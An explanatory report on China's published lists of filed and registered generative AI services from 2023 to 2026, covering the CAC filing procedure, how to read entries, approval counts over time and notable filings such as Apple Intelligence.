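# China's published lists of approved generative AI services, 2023 to 2026

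## How a service gets on the list and what an entry says

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, publishes lists of the generative AI services that have cleared its procedures for public release in mainland China. These services produce text, images, audio or video, and they range from general chatbots to the voice assistant in a car. New entries now appear every two months. The CAC's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications at 31 October 2026. A filed service runs on a model that the provider built or modified. A registered application directly calls a model that has already been filed.

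The legal basis is a single article in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued jointly with six other central agencies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023.

### Who has to file

Article 17 applies to generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase no regulation defines. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and complete the filing procedures of an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms. Officials interpret the phrase as covering far more than news apps and social networks. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared China's system with Britain's in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* and found that in practice the duty covers all public-facing AI services, including image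 generators and programming interfaces (APIs) open to users, wherever the developer is based. A Chinese compliance guide by 崔, 范 and colleagues, *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, also warns companies against interpreting the phrase narrowly. It adds that running a service as a public beta test does not exempt it, since the testers are members of the public.

Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A firm may therefore train a model, or give its own staff a chatbot, without filing anything. The April 2023 draft did not include this exemption. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a law firm's commentary on the final text, thought it would greatly reduce the burden on model research and ease companies' worries about internal use. The limits of the exemption are unclear, though. Bit Wise,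 in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reports industry anecdotes of regulators extending the procedure to some products meant only for business customers. The article, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

### One application, step by step

A company in Guangzhou that has trained its own chatbot begins with the provincial CAC office. 崔 and colleagues describe the process, and the city industry bureau's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, covers it more briefly. The Guangdong office first holds a preliminary test, to which the company sends two or three people from its product, compliance and algorithm teams. The office releases the application documents only if the company passes. The Beijing office also runs a test on its premises before it hands out the form. The Shanghai office asks for a description of the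 model and the technical plan.

The provider then assesses its own service, which is most of the work of getting listed. Since 1 November 2025, this assessment has been based on a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). An annex lists 31 risks. Eight concern forbidden content, such as incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve cover commercial violations and violations of other people's rights, such as privacy or the use of someone's likeness. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter chiefly for sensitive uses such as medical information.

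The company builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords covering these risks and updates it weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight forbidden-content risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The company also writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31. This threshold applies to the model's raw output, so the company cannot reach it by filtering bad answers afterwards. The company may not use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

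Two further sets, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model declines to answer. One contains questions it must refuse, and the other contains questions it must not refuse, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A model that refuses every question about China would therefore fail. Where a model runs on the user's phone or computer, the standard also requires a local safety module that screens output, keeps logs and updates its keywords whenever the device is online.

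The company gives the provincial office an application form, a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the rules its data annotators follow, the keyword list and the test questions. It also supplies test accounts. Guangdong asks for twenty, ten with the safety filters on and ten without. Officials check the papers and test the chatbot. If they find problems, they return the application with comments, and the company corrects the papers or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once satisfied, they forward the file to the national CAC, which convenes experts, consults the industry and police authorities, and runs its own technical test. A service that passes receives a filing number and a line in the published list, while one that fails at this stage has to submit a new application.

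The procedure was less settled in 2024. Bit Wise got conflicting answers on whether provincial offices tested models or only passed on documents, and on whether the company or the CAC started the process. According to the later guides, both the provincial offices and the CAC test models. Outsiders have little evidence of how thorough the tests are. Pi and colleagues worked from public documents and could not observe how officials verify what companies submit. The American translators of the Standardization Administration of China's text doubt that its stricter demands can be enforced in such a competitive industry.

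### Registration and the algorithm registry

Registration (登记, *dengji*) is the lighter procedure, for a company that builds an application on a filed model without changing the model. The local CAC office handles it. The applicant submits proof that the underlying model has completed filing, a keyword list, test questions and test accounts, but no safety assessment report. It receives an "online number" instead of a filing number. A company that fine-tunes the model must file instead. In the procedure that 崔 and colleagues set out, the provincial office tests the application and returns it if the result is poor, so Pi and colleagues probably understate the scrutiny when they describe registration as mainly record-keeping, without substantive approval beforehand.

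The algorithm registry is separate from the lists of approved services and predates them. It began with the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user sees in a feed. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) covers the first batch of thirty entries, from August 2022. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, voices and video that algorithms generate or alter, extended the registry to generative systems. These duties remained in force after the Interim Measures were introduced, and *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) lists them among the current requirements. A public chatbot therefore commonly appears in both the registry and the lists of approved services. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the algorithm registry was largely a formality and that the generative AI filing was the main obstacle.

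| Record | What an entry covers | Who handles it | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed services | A public service on the provider's own or modified model | Provincial CAC office, then national CAC | 1,245 (October 2026) |
| Registered applications | An application that calls a filed model unchanged | Local CAC office | 955 (October 2026) |
| Algorithm registry | One algorithm, for recommendation, search, dispatch, media generation and so on | National CAC, through an online portal | 5,822 (November 2025) |

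English-language sources often conflate these lists, partly because many translate both Chinese terms as "registration". This greatly affects the totals. When Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms, the CAC's total of filed services was 611. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a study of the CAC's records up to April 2025 by the consultancy Trivium China, added 3,234 entries from the algorithm registry to 505 from the newer lists to get 3,739 "registered" generative tools. Even 505 is too high for filed services alone. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) gave the official total of 346 as of 31 March, and registered applications probably account for most of the difference.

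### Reading an entry

An entry for a filed service is one table row with the model's name, the company or institution that filed it, the place, the filing number and the filing date. The Beijing start-up Moonshot, for example, reproduces the details for its chatbot Kimi on its own site. Its *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) lists the model as "Moonshot (Kimi Large Model)", the filing entity as Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd., the number as Beijing-MoonShot-20231016 and the filing date as 3 November 2023.

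The number has a place, a name and a date, in that order. Beijing-MathGPT-20231016 is the number for a mathematics model from the education company TAL. The name in ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116 is Chinese written in Latin letters and means "Cainiao logistics large model". Cainiao is Alibaba's delivery arm. Some numbers start with a type of owner instead of a place. ZhongYangQiYe-KunLun-202408090002 starts with the words for "central enterprise", a company under the central government. The four digits after its date look like a serial number.

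The date in a filing number can be mistaken for the filing date. Kimi's number contains the date 16 October 2023, eighteen days before the filing date that Moonshot gives, and the number for TAL's model contains the same date. It may mark an earlier point in the review, so the separate filing date is a better guide to when a service was approved.

Kimi also has an entry in the algorithm registry, dated June 2024 and numbered 110108896786101240023. The long number is the quickest way to tell the two records apart. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires every generative application already online to show the name of the model it uses and the filing or online number in a prominent place or on its product page.

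The public sees very little of what a company submits. The regulator does not publish the safety assessment report, the annotation rules, the blocked keywords, the test questions or most of the answers on the application form, which asks about the sources and size of the training data, the computing resources, the use of outside cloud providers and the intended users. The algorithm registry is similar. Sheehan and Du found from its user manual that companies had to name their training data sets and upload a security self-assessment, while the public saw descriptions so general that an outsider could have guessed them.

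An entry also does not identify the version of a model. Moonshot's notice, updated in July 2026, covers a family of websites and apps but still lists only the filing from November 2023. Providers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and under the national standard they should repeat their in-house assessment after a major upgrade, but the public entry may stay the same in both cases.

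### A record or a licence

The Chinese word for filing, 备案 (*bei'an*), means putting something on record, and the official texts use it in that sense. The CAC's notices describe services as having "completed filing" and do not call them approved. The Interim Measures cover licences separately, in Article 23, which requires a provider to obtain an administrative licence where another law or regulation demands one. The drafting history also supports reading filing as a record rather than an approval. The April draft required providers to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering a service to the public, according to the Library of Congress' *China*, a summary of the final text from July 2023. The final Chinese wording of Article 17 requires providers to carry out an assessment but does not say that they must do so before launch.

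Two scholars of Chinese AI policy drew opposite conclusions from what happened next. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many firms now only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices and needed no licence. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the algorithm registry study, wrote that officials treated the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they felt satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise used the 2024 interviews to try to settle the disagreement, and the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. Officials got access to models before launch, and some companies went through several rounds of fine-tuning before the CAC was satisfied. One lawyer said it was not really possible to fail, since a company that did not pass adjusted its model and tried again. Some companies could repeat this for a long time. Zhang's account fits the algorithm registry, or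 the later registration of applications, much better than it fits filing.

Pi and colleagues reached the same view from the documents two years later. They class the Chinese system as pre-market approval because a provider needs a number before it may operate and regulators can refuse one. Local officials sometimes describe it this way too. The Beijing Municipal Government wrote in *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) that the Mercedes-Benz in-car assistant had passed review by several national authorities and was "approved for operation".

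Pi and colleagues use "Beian" too broadly in one respect, because they apply it to the algorithm registry as well as to filing and registration. In their own comparison, they describe the registry's check as only procedural. The 2022 rules allow a provider to enter an algorithm up to ten working days after launch, although some app stores now ask for the number before they will list an app. Pi and colleagues also state that they studied the system's design, so their work does not show how officials behave from day to day.

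Enforcement has been looser than the word "licence" suggests. Among the 2025 cases that 崔 and colleagues collected, the CAC's Jiangsu office found 50 websites and 42 apps offering generative functions without filing or registration, and gave them a deadline to comply. Shanghai's office opened penalty cases against three websites only after they switched banned functions back on. The Interim Measures provide for warnings and orders to correct, and for suspension if a provider refuses to correct the problem or the violation is serious. The final text dropped the draft's fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

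A service can run for a while without permission. But for a company that wants to lawfully launch a chatbot on its own model and keep it running, filing works as a licence, whatever the law calls it. The CAC publishes only successful applications, so the lists can't show how many companies are still waiting or have given up.

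## August 2023 to December 2024: from the first approvals to an official list

News of the first approvals broke at about 11 p.m. on 30 August 2023, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023). The search company Baidu ended the waiting list for its chatbot, Ernie Bot, and put the app up for download. Other companies followed on 31 August, sixteen days after the Interim Measures took effect. Most outlets named eight organisations. The cities and products in the table below come from Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and the last column comes mainly from Reuters' *China's Baidu, others make ChatGPT-like bots publicly available* (2023) and Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023).

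| Organisation | City | Product | Position on 31 August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Beijing | Ernie Bot | Open to the public |
| ByteDance (Douyin) | Beijing | Yunque, the model behind the chatbot Doubao | Chatbot open; no comment from the company |
| Zhipu AI | Beijing | GLM | Open to the public |
| Baichuan | Beijing | Baichuan | Open to the public |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Beijing | Zidong Taichu | Reportedly approved but not yet launched |
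| SenseTime | Shanghai | SenseChat | Open to the public |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | ABAB | Approval confirmed by the company |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | Intern (Shusheng) | Reportedly approved |

### Four, eight or eleven

Reported totals differed partly because Reuters counted four launches (Baidu, SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu), while most other outlets counted eight approvals.

Global Times' *Chinese ChatGPT rivals start to open access to general public* (2023) credits the figure of eleven to the Chinese news site bjnews.com and adds that Tencent, Huawei and the speech-recognition company iFlytek had reportedly received approval too. Those three bring the usual list of eight to eleven. All three are headquartered outside Beijing and Shanghai, so the list of eight may have included only those two cities' share of a larger batch.

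A different set of three companies would also bring the total to eleven. A broker's note of 1 September, carried in Yicai Global's *Zheshang Securities* (2023), lists the same eight and names iFlytek, Alibaba and the security company 360 as the next expected to open their models. iFlytek is in both sets and is the strongest candidate for ninth, since it told China Daily on 31 August that it was in the first batch to finish filing. Alibaba's position was less clear. Its cloud division told Reuters that it had "completed filings" and was waiting to launch, which could mean either that it had applied or that it had been approved.

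The CAC almost certainly published no names that day. KrASIA and Pandaily credit the announcement to the Chinese authorities, but neither cites an official notice. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter and company confirmations, and the CAC did not answer its request for comment. Alibaba Cloud said on 31 August that it expected "relevant local departments" to release the first list within a week, which would make little sense if a list were already out. In January 2024, *China Approves Over 40 AI Models For Public Use in 6 Months*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, noted that the government had still not disclosed the exact list.

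### What changed for users

Before the approvals, companies could offer chatbots to the public only in small tests. Ernie Bot had been invitation-only since 16 March, and its entry in the algorithm registry in June had not changed that. Yicai Global counted almost 80 large language models launched in China with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. On 31 August anyone in China could sign up for the few that had opened, and Ernie Bot went to the top of Apple's Chinese chart of free apps.

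After the approvals, Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8 per cent in Hong Kong and SenseTime's by as much as 7.3 per cent. Baidu's gain had shrunk to 2.12 per cent by the close, according to Global Times' *China approves first batch of AI language models* (2023).

The newly opened chatbots avoided many political subjects. Deutsche Welle's *Tech giant Baidu leads rollout of AI chatbots* (2023) pointed to the tight control of information about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and to the rule that services must "adhere to the core values of socialism". In *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲* ("Innovation and censorship in China's large language models", 2024), Asei Ito, an economist at the University of Tokyo, and the journalist Kota Takaguchi collected examples from Western press tests of Ernie Bot. When asked sensitive questions, the chatbot changed the subject, claimed not to know, repeated the government's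 position, or refused and ended the conversation. It avoided questions about unemployment and called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a "military conflict".

Ito and Takaguchi also tested twelve models that anyone can download, eight of them Chinese and four from the American company Meta. They wrote fifty sensitive questions in Chinese and asked each model every question three times. The Chinese models avoided 15.2 per cent of the questions on average, and Meta's avoided 0.16 per cent. Even the most evasive Chinese model answered about 70 per cent. Meta's models were not necessarily more informative. One described Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for democracy, as a constitution that the Communist Party issued in 1921.

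The 15.2 per cent figure is probably too low for the public chatbots. Ito and Takaguchi searched the replies for stock phrases such as an apology or "as an AI language model", so they counted a reply that repeated the official line as an answer. They also tested models without the filters that companies add to their public services. In a June 2023 presentation, the founder of 360 described a system that checked both the user's question and the model's answer, ended the conversation if it found a sensitive term, and updated its list of terms every ten minutes.

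Companies also had commercial reasons to be careful. In October 2023 iFlytek's shares fell by almost 10 per cent at one point after reports that its AI had called Mao Zedong narrow-minded and intolerant. Ito and Takaguchi found no sign that the authorities punished the company.

### The next batches

Alibaba opened its model, Tongyi Qianwen, to the public on 13 September 2023. Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023) cites the company's statement that the authorities had approved the model. The later Reuters report that put Alibaba in the August batch was therefore probably wrong. 360 opened its model, 360 Zhinao, on 20 September.

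TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) gives the fullest account of the following months. It dates the next large batch to 4 November and names eleven products, including models from the delivery company Meituan, Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Moonshot's Kimi was also in this batch and was filed on 3 November, so in this case the press date was only a day late. By the end of December four more companies had announced filings, including Alibaba again, for a model under its Quark brand.

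In late January 2024, another 14 models from 13 companies received approval. TMTPost calls this the third batch, while Reuters calls it the fourth because it counts the December approvals as a separate batch. There was no official list, so newsrooms grouped the approvals into batches themselves. Companies were not always a reliable source either. Xiaomi, the phone maker, told TMTPost that it was unaware of any approval for its voice assistant, which most reports listed near the top.

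The January group was more specialised than the earlier ones. Besides general models from 01.AI and others, it included a tool for analysing cybersecurity threats, a video generator, a CV editor from a recruitment site and a chatbot for discussing books. *China approves 14 large language models and enterprise applications* (Jiang, 2024) describes this as a shift towards particular industries. Press reports now put the total approved at "more than 40". In November, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had said that China already had 238 large language models and called the rush to build them a huge waste of resources.

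### The list of 2 April 2024

The CAC published its first official list on 2 April 2024, seven months after the first approvals. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2024), a monthly index of new regulations, records it as an announcement "on the release of information on filed generative AI services". The entries already had the basic fields of today's list, including model name and filing number, according to DataGuidance's *CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services* (2024). Local CAC offices were to publish their own filings, and the national office would compile them on its website. The Guangzhou filing guide gives the April page's address for looking up completed filings and describes the list as regularly updated.

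The list had 117 entries, covering filings up to the end of March, far more than the press had found. The CAC later put the total for the end of 2023 at 64. The press count of "more than 40" included 14 models approved in January, which leaves about thirty at most for 2023. Journalists had therefore missed more than half of that year's filings, presumably because they heard mainly about companies that were well known or keen to advertise their approval.

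The official list also resolved part of the disagreement over the first batch. It included Huawei, so the company had completed a filing by March 2024, but not necessarily by 31 August 2023.

Ito and Takaguchi sorted the 117 entries by type of company, though they wrongly name the industry ministry as the body that keeps the list. Internet and IT companies had 51 entries, AI specialists 31, research institutions 3, and businesses outside the technology sector 32, of which 24 dated from 2024. Businesses outside the sector accounted for about 13 per cent of the entries up to December 2023 and 44 per cent of those from January to March 2024, so the shift that Jiang noticed in one batch was real and quite large. Beijing had 51 entries, Shanghai 24, Guangdong 19, Zhejiang 7 and the rest of the country 16.

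Some well-known models were missing, including Wudao, a large model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The exemption for models not open to the public may explain this. But Huawei, which sold its model only to businesses, had filed anyway. Ito and Takaguchi concluded that companies were handling the filing requirement in different ways.

Their dates put 55 of the 117 entries in 2024, leaving 62 for 2023, two fewer than the CAC's 64. Sorting the entries by the earlier dates in their filing numbers cannot explain the gap, because that would move too many into 2023.

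### From 117 to 302

Officials gave several totals within about two weeks in August 2024. At a conference early in the month, the CAC's vice minister Wang Jingtao said there were more than 180 approved models and 564 million registered users, TechNode reported. A CAC official told Xinhua that there were more than 190 models and over 600 million registered users, Yicai Global (2024) reported on 13 August. *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs* (Jiang, 2024) gave 188 models. The CAC's annual report, published in July 2025, also gives 188 for August, so "more than 190" was probably imprecise.

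Jiang's article adds that regulators had been approving more than one model a day for six months. The official totals rule this out. The list grew by 124 between the end of December 2023 and August 2024, from 64 to 188. Even if all 124 had been added within six months, the rate would have been about two every three days. The mistake may come from the January press count, which was so low that later growth looked faster than it was.

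The user figures count registrations, and someone with accounts on three chatbots may appear three times, so the headline's figure of 600 million people is probably too high. The official figure for the end of the year was still "more than 600 million".

By 31 December 2024 the CAC had counted 302 filed services, 238 of them added that year, according to an official statement summarised in MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025). That leaves 64 for 2023, the same figure that *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports from the CAC's annual report. The list had grown almost fivefold in a year. In August 2023 an analyst at Blue Lotus Capital Advisors had told Reuters that approvals might soon lead the industry to consolidate, leaving only companies with strong data and technology. Instead, the number of companies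 completing the procedure rose, although a filing does not mean that a service has many users or makes money.

The same statement reported 105 registered applications for 2024. CGTN's *China's generative AI service users surpass 600 million* (2025) omitted that figure and used the word "registration" for the 302 filed services.

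## January 2025 to October 2026: faster growth and the pace of approval

The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 1,245 on 31 October 2026. It also began to publish more often. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, the notice of 11 July 2025 was the last to cover a whole quarter, and each notice since 10 September 2025 has covered two months. The notices usually come out one to three weeks after the period they cover.

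In the table, "new" means the increase since the row above, so the first two increases cover three months each and the others two.

| Date | Filed services | New | Registered applications | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2024 | 302 | | 105 | |
| End of March 2025 | 346 | 44 | 159 | 54 |
| End of June 2025 | 439 | 93 | 233 | 74 |
| End of August 2025 | 538 | 99 | 263 | 30 |
| End of October 2025 | 611 | 73 | 306 | 43 |
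| End of December 2025 | 748 | 137 | 435 | 129 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 48 | 481 | 46 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 72 | 530 | 49 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 120 | 598 | 68 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 |

The totals for June and December 2025 come from two MLex reports, *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The August 2025 figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center's *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025), and the October figures, which are as of 1 November, come from GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025). The February 2026 totals come from Digital Policy Alert. The April totals are the February totals plus the 72 filings and 49 registrations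 that Digital Policy Alert reports for March and April. The June and August 2026 figures come from two reports by the business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

The figure of 159 registrations for March 2025 comes from subtracting the 74 new registrations that MLex reports between April and June from the resulting total of 233. Together with the 346 filings, those 159 registrations account for the 505 entries that Trivium China took from the newer lists.

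GMT8 Press reports 35 new registrations for September and October 2025, but the totals rose by 43. The outlet may have made a mistake, or local offices may have added eight late entries. MLex says the 748 filings made by the end of 2025 began in April 2024, when the CAC first published a list, but they go back to 2023.

The totals never fall, and wherever the CAC has reported new filings separately, they account for the whole increase. Article 17 of the Interim Measures also covers cancelling a filing, so either no provider has cancelled one or, more likely, the CAC does not deduct cancellations. The figure of 1,245 therefore counts filings completed since 2023, and some of those services may have closed.

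### New filings per month

The CAC completed about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in January to October 2026. Comparing the last two averages understates the growth, because the 2026 figure leaves out November and December, the busiest two months of 2025. From January to October, the CAC completed 309 filings in 2025 and 497 in 2026, an increase of about 60 per cent.

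The pace varies a lot within a year. There were fewer than 15 filings a month in the first quarter of 2025 and 24 a month in January and February 2026, compared with 68 a month at the end of 2025. The Spring Festival holiday probably explains part of the slow start, though the CAC has not commented on it. A single notice is also a poor guide to the annual total. At the January and February rate, there would have been 288 filings in all of 2026, but the CAC had passed that number by the end of August.

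Demand also grew quickly. The China Internet Network Information Center estimated that 515 million people in China were using generative AI in June 2025, up by 266 million in six months, which gave companies a much larger market for new services. The same report gives a figure of more than 3.1 billion registered users by July, over twice the country's population, because it again counts accounts rather than people.

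### Registrations overtake filings

Local CAC offices completed 520 registrations from January to October 2026, and the national CAC completed 497 filings. Registrations made up 31 per cent of all new entries in 2024, 43 per cent in 2025 and 51 per cent in the first ten months of 2026. A growing share of newly cleared products therefore call a filed model without changing it.

Registrations' lead over filings is recent, though, and depends on one notice. Up to the end of August 2026, filings were ahead by 364 to 296, but there were 224 registrations in the next two months. Registrations had also led in the first quarter of 2025, by 54 to 44, before falling behind for fifteen months.

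Administrative timing may explain part of the jump. Beijing announced 106 registrations at once in November 2026, according to a headline listed beside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), while Shanghai announced five that month. If all 106 belong to the September and October count, they make up nearly half of it. Some of the newly registered products may also have been online for months, since provincial offices had been telling unregistered sites and apps to comply.

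The two counts do not cleanly separate models from applications. Because fine-tuned models need a filing, the filed services include many products that most people would call applications, such as the Mercedes-Benz in-car assistant. If a company stops fine-tuning and calls a filed model directly, its next product will appear in the other count, though users may notice no difference.

New versions of a model do not add to the count either. *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian's analysis of Chinese AI filings up to November 2025, found only one entry each for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. The figures support only the conclusion that more companies are offering the public an unmodified model and completing the paperwork for it. They do not show that Chinese companies are building fewer models, and filings were rising at the same time.

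### How long one application takes

The number of approvals per month can rise even if companies wait just as long for each one. If the CAC doubled its staff and twice as many companies applied, it could complete twice as many filings without shortening anyone's wait.

Qian estimates that the review takes two to five months for a model and two to three months for a deployment, her term for a product that uses an existing model unchanged, but says the time can vary significantly from case to case. These are the best estimates available, but nobody can check them against the lists, because the lists give filing dates but not application dates.

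Reported waiting times also depend on when the count starts. Qian's estimate covers the official review, which a company can enter only once its model is fully developed, but not the company's own safety assessment or any preliminary test. A company that counts from its first meeting with the provincial office could easily report a longer wait than one that counts from its final submission.

Multiplying the monthly approval rate by the waiting time gives a rough estimate of the queue. If the CAC completes 50 filings a month and each takes two to five months, between 100 and 250 applications that will eventually succeed are under review at any one time. The full queue is larger because it also includes applications that will fail or that companies will abandon.

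The Cyberspace Administration of China reports completed filings and registrations, and its latest notice also lists one change to an existing filing. It does not publish how many applications it receives, returns or refuses, so outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate. The 133 filings of September and October 2026 could have come from 140 applicants or from 1,000. Even a count of refusals would not be enough, because companies can revise and resubmit.

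### The surge after DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that other companies could download and build on. Qian found that recorded deployments surged about three months after the release, which she connects with companies rushing to put DeepSeek into their products. Records of newly developed models surged about six months after the release, which she connects with developers rushing out models to compete with R1.

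The timing fits her estimates of how long the review takes. If a deployment appeared after three months and spent two to three of them in review, the company had at most a month to build it, which is feasible for a product that calls a finished model. The developer of a model that appeared after six months had between one and four months, which is short for training a large model from scratch but long enough to fine-tune one or finish one already in progress. DeepSeek's own service had completed filing by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua, so other companies could register products that called it.

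The CAC's totals partly support this account. Registrations and filings both peaked roughly when Qian says they did. Registrations rose from 18 a month in the first quarter of 2025 to 25 a month in the second, then fell to 15 a month in July and August. Filings rose from 15 a month to 31 over the same two quarters, reached about 50 a month in July and August, and fell to 37 a month in September and October.

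Filings rose in much the same way in 2026, from 24 a month in January and February to 60 in May and June, without a release like R1 that January. This weakens the evidence for the second surge, since part of the 2025 rise was probably the usual recovery from a slow start to the year. The spring 2025 peak in registrations is harder to attribute to the season, because registrations in 2026 kept rising through the summer instead of falling back. DeepSeek is a plausible cause of that peak.

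Neither surge was the largest of the period. Filings and registrations both jumped in November and December 2025, about ten months after R1, and registrations jumped again in the second half of 2026. By then companies had many other models to choose from. Qian's data end too early to cover most of this growth.

### Low counts and the cost of regulation

The rules clearly did not hold the number of services at its 2024 level. The Interim Measures stayed in force, yet the monthly number of filings rose to two and a half times what it had been in 2024. The national standard for safety assessments took effect on 1 November 2025, and the next two months were the busiest of the whole period. Many of those companies must have applied before the standard applied to them, but the CAC also completed at least 120 filings in every two-month period from May 2026, when nearly all applicants would have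 had to meet it. This growth makes it harder to argue that regulation was slowing innovation, a conclusion that was easy to draw in early 2024 from a press count of just over 40 approved models, which was itself far too low.

The filing requirement may still have slowed launches. Nobody knows how many services would have launched without it, and a wait of two to five months hurts a company that has a finished product and competitors who release new versions several times a year. The number of listed services is also a weak measure of innovation, since a modest fine-tune of a model that anyone can download gets a full entry.

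### On-device and human-like services

On 15 July 2026, five days after its regular notice, the CAC published a separate one for seven generative AI services that run on phones. 新华网's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reproduces the text, which specifically names Apple Intelligence. The other six were Huawei's Xiaoyi, OPPO's AndesGPT, vivo's on-device model, Xiaomi's HyperAI, Samsung's Galaxy AI and a Doubao model for phones from ZTE's Nubia brand.

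All seven have the same filing date, 8 July 2026, according to 新浪网's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026). Seven competing manufacturers are unlikely to have finished separate reviews on the same day, so the CAC probably grouped them. If so, some may have been ready earlier and waited for the rest. For these entries at least, the filing date is weak evidence of how long the review took.

The CAC listed three more phone services on 23 September. It counted the earlier seven in its total for July and August and these three in its total for September and October, so the 1,245 includes all ten. The CAC does not explain in its notices why on-device services have their own label. One practical difference is that an on-device model can answer without contacting the company's servers, where a provider would normally filter the output.

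Several of these manufacturers were already on the list. Huawei was listed by March 2024, and MLex names Xiaomi among the companies with new filings in April to June 2025. An on-device service evidently counts as new even when its provider has filed before, so these services add a little to the growth in 2026.

The notice for September and October 2026 also includes one service for "human-like interaction" (拟人化互动), a label not used in earlier notices. The term suggests a companion chatbot or another product that plays the part of a person. Similar products may have completed filing earlier, but the older entries had no label that would identify them.

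### Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of AI features for rewriting and summarising text, ranking notifications and generating images. The company introduced it in 2024 with its iOS 18 phone software, but not on iPhones sold in mainland China. In July 2026, Apple's Chinese product pages still described those phones only as "ready for" the service.

The filing of 8 July covered the iPhone. A local subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), made the filing, according to 新浪网's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026). Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) named Baidu and Alibaba as Apple's reported partners, but later reports give Alibaba the main role. In August, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Apple had trained a language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. Alibaba has said that its Qwen models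 will provide text and image understanding and content generation through Siri and Apple's writing tools. A model that Apple trained for China would explain why the service went through filing rather than the lighter registration.

On 9 November 2026 the CAC's Shanghai office announced that Apple had completed filing for two further uses of the service, on tablets and laptops. 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that some features became available in a test version on 4 November and that Apple planned a public release in December with iOS 27.3.

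Apple had its iPhone filing about five months before the planned launch, so a filing can come well before ordinary users get a service. The earlier wait, from 2024 to July 2026, does not show how long the review took, because Apple's application date is not public and the company also had to find Chinese partners and prepare a model. The extension also shows that a filing can be specific to a type of device. Apple went back to the regulator to offer the same service on tablets and laptops, whereas Moonshot's entry for Kimi has stayed the same through years of new versions. EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026) reported that Apple had not given a launch date for those devices when the Shanghai office made its announcement.

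## What researchers infer about companies and regions

The CAC does not sort its entries by owner, industry or region, but three studies have. All three rely mostly on the much larger algorithm registry, so many of their findings are about registry entries rather than approved services.

### Three sets of records

Trivium China, a consultancy, copied the CAC's records up to April 2025 into one spreadsheet of 3,739 entries, of which only 505 are filed services or registered applications. It added labels for each owner's parent company, industry, and any ties to the state. It produced some of these labels in bulk and checked only a sample, so it calls its findings preliminary.

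Trivium China also estimated that the CAC was approving 250 to 300 new tools a month. Most of these tools are registry entries, so the figure is not a rate of model approvals. Filings and registrations together came to only about 33 a month in early 2025.

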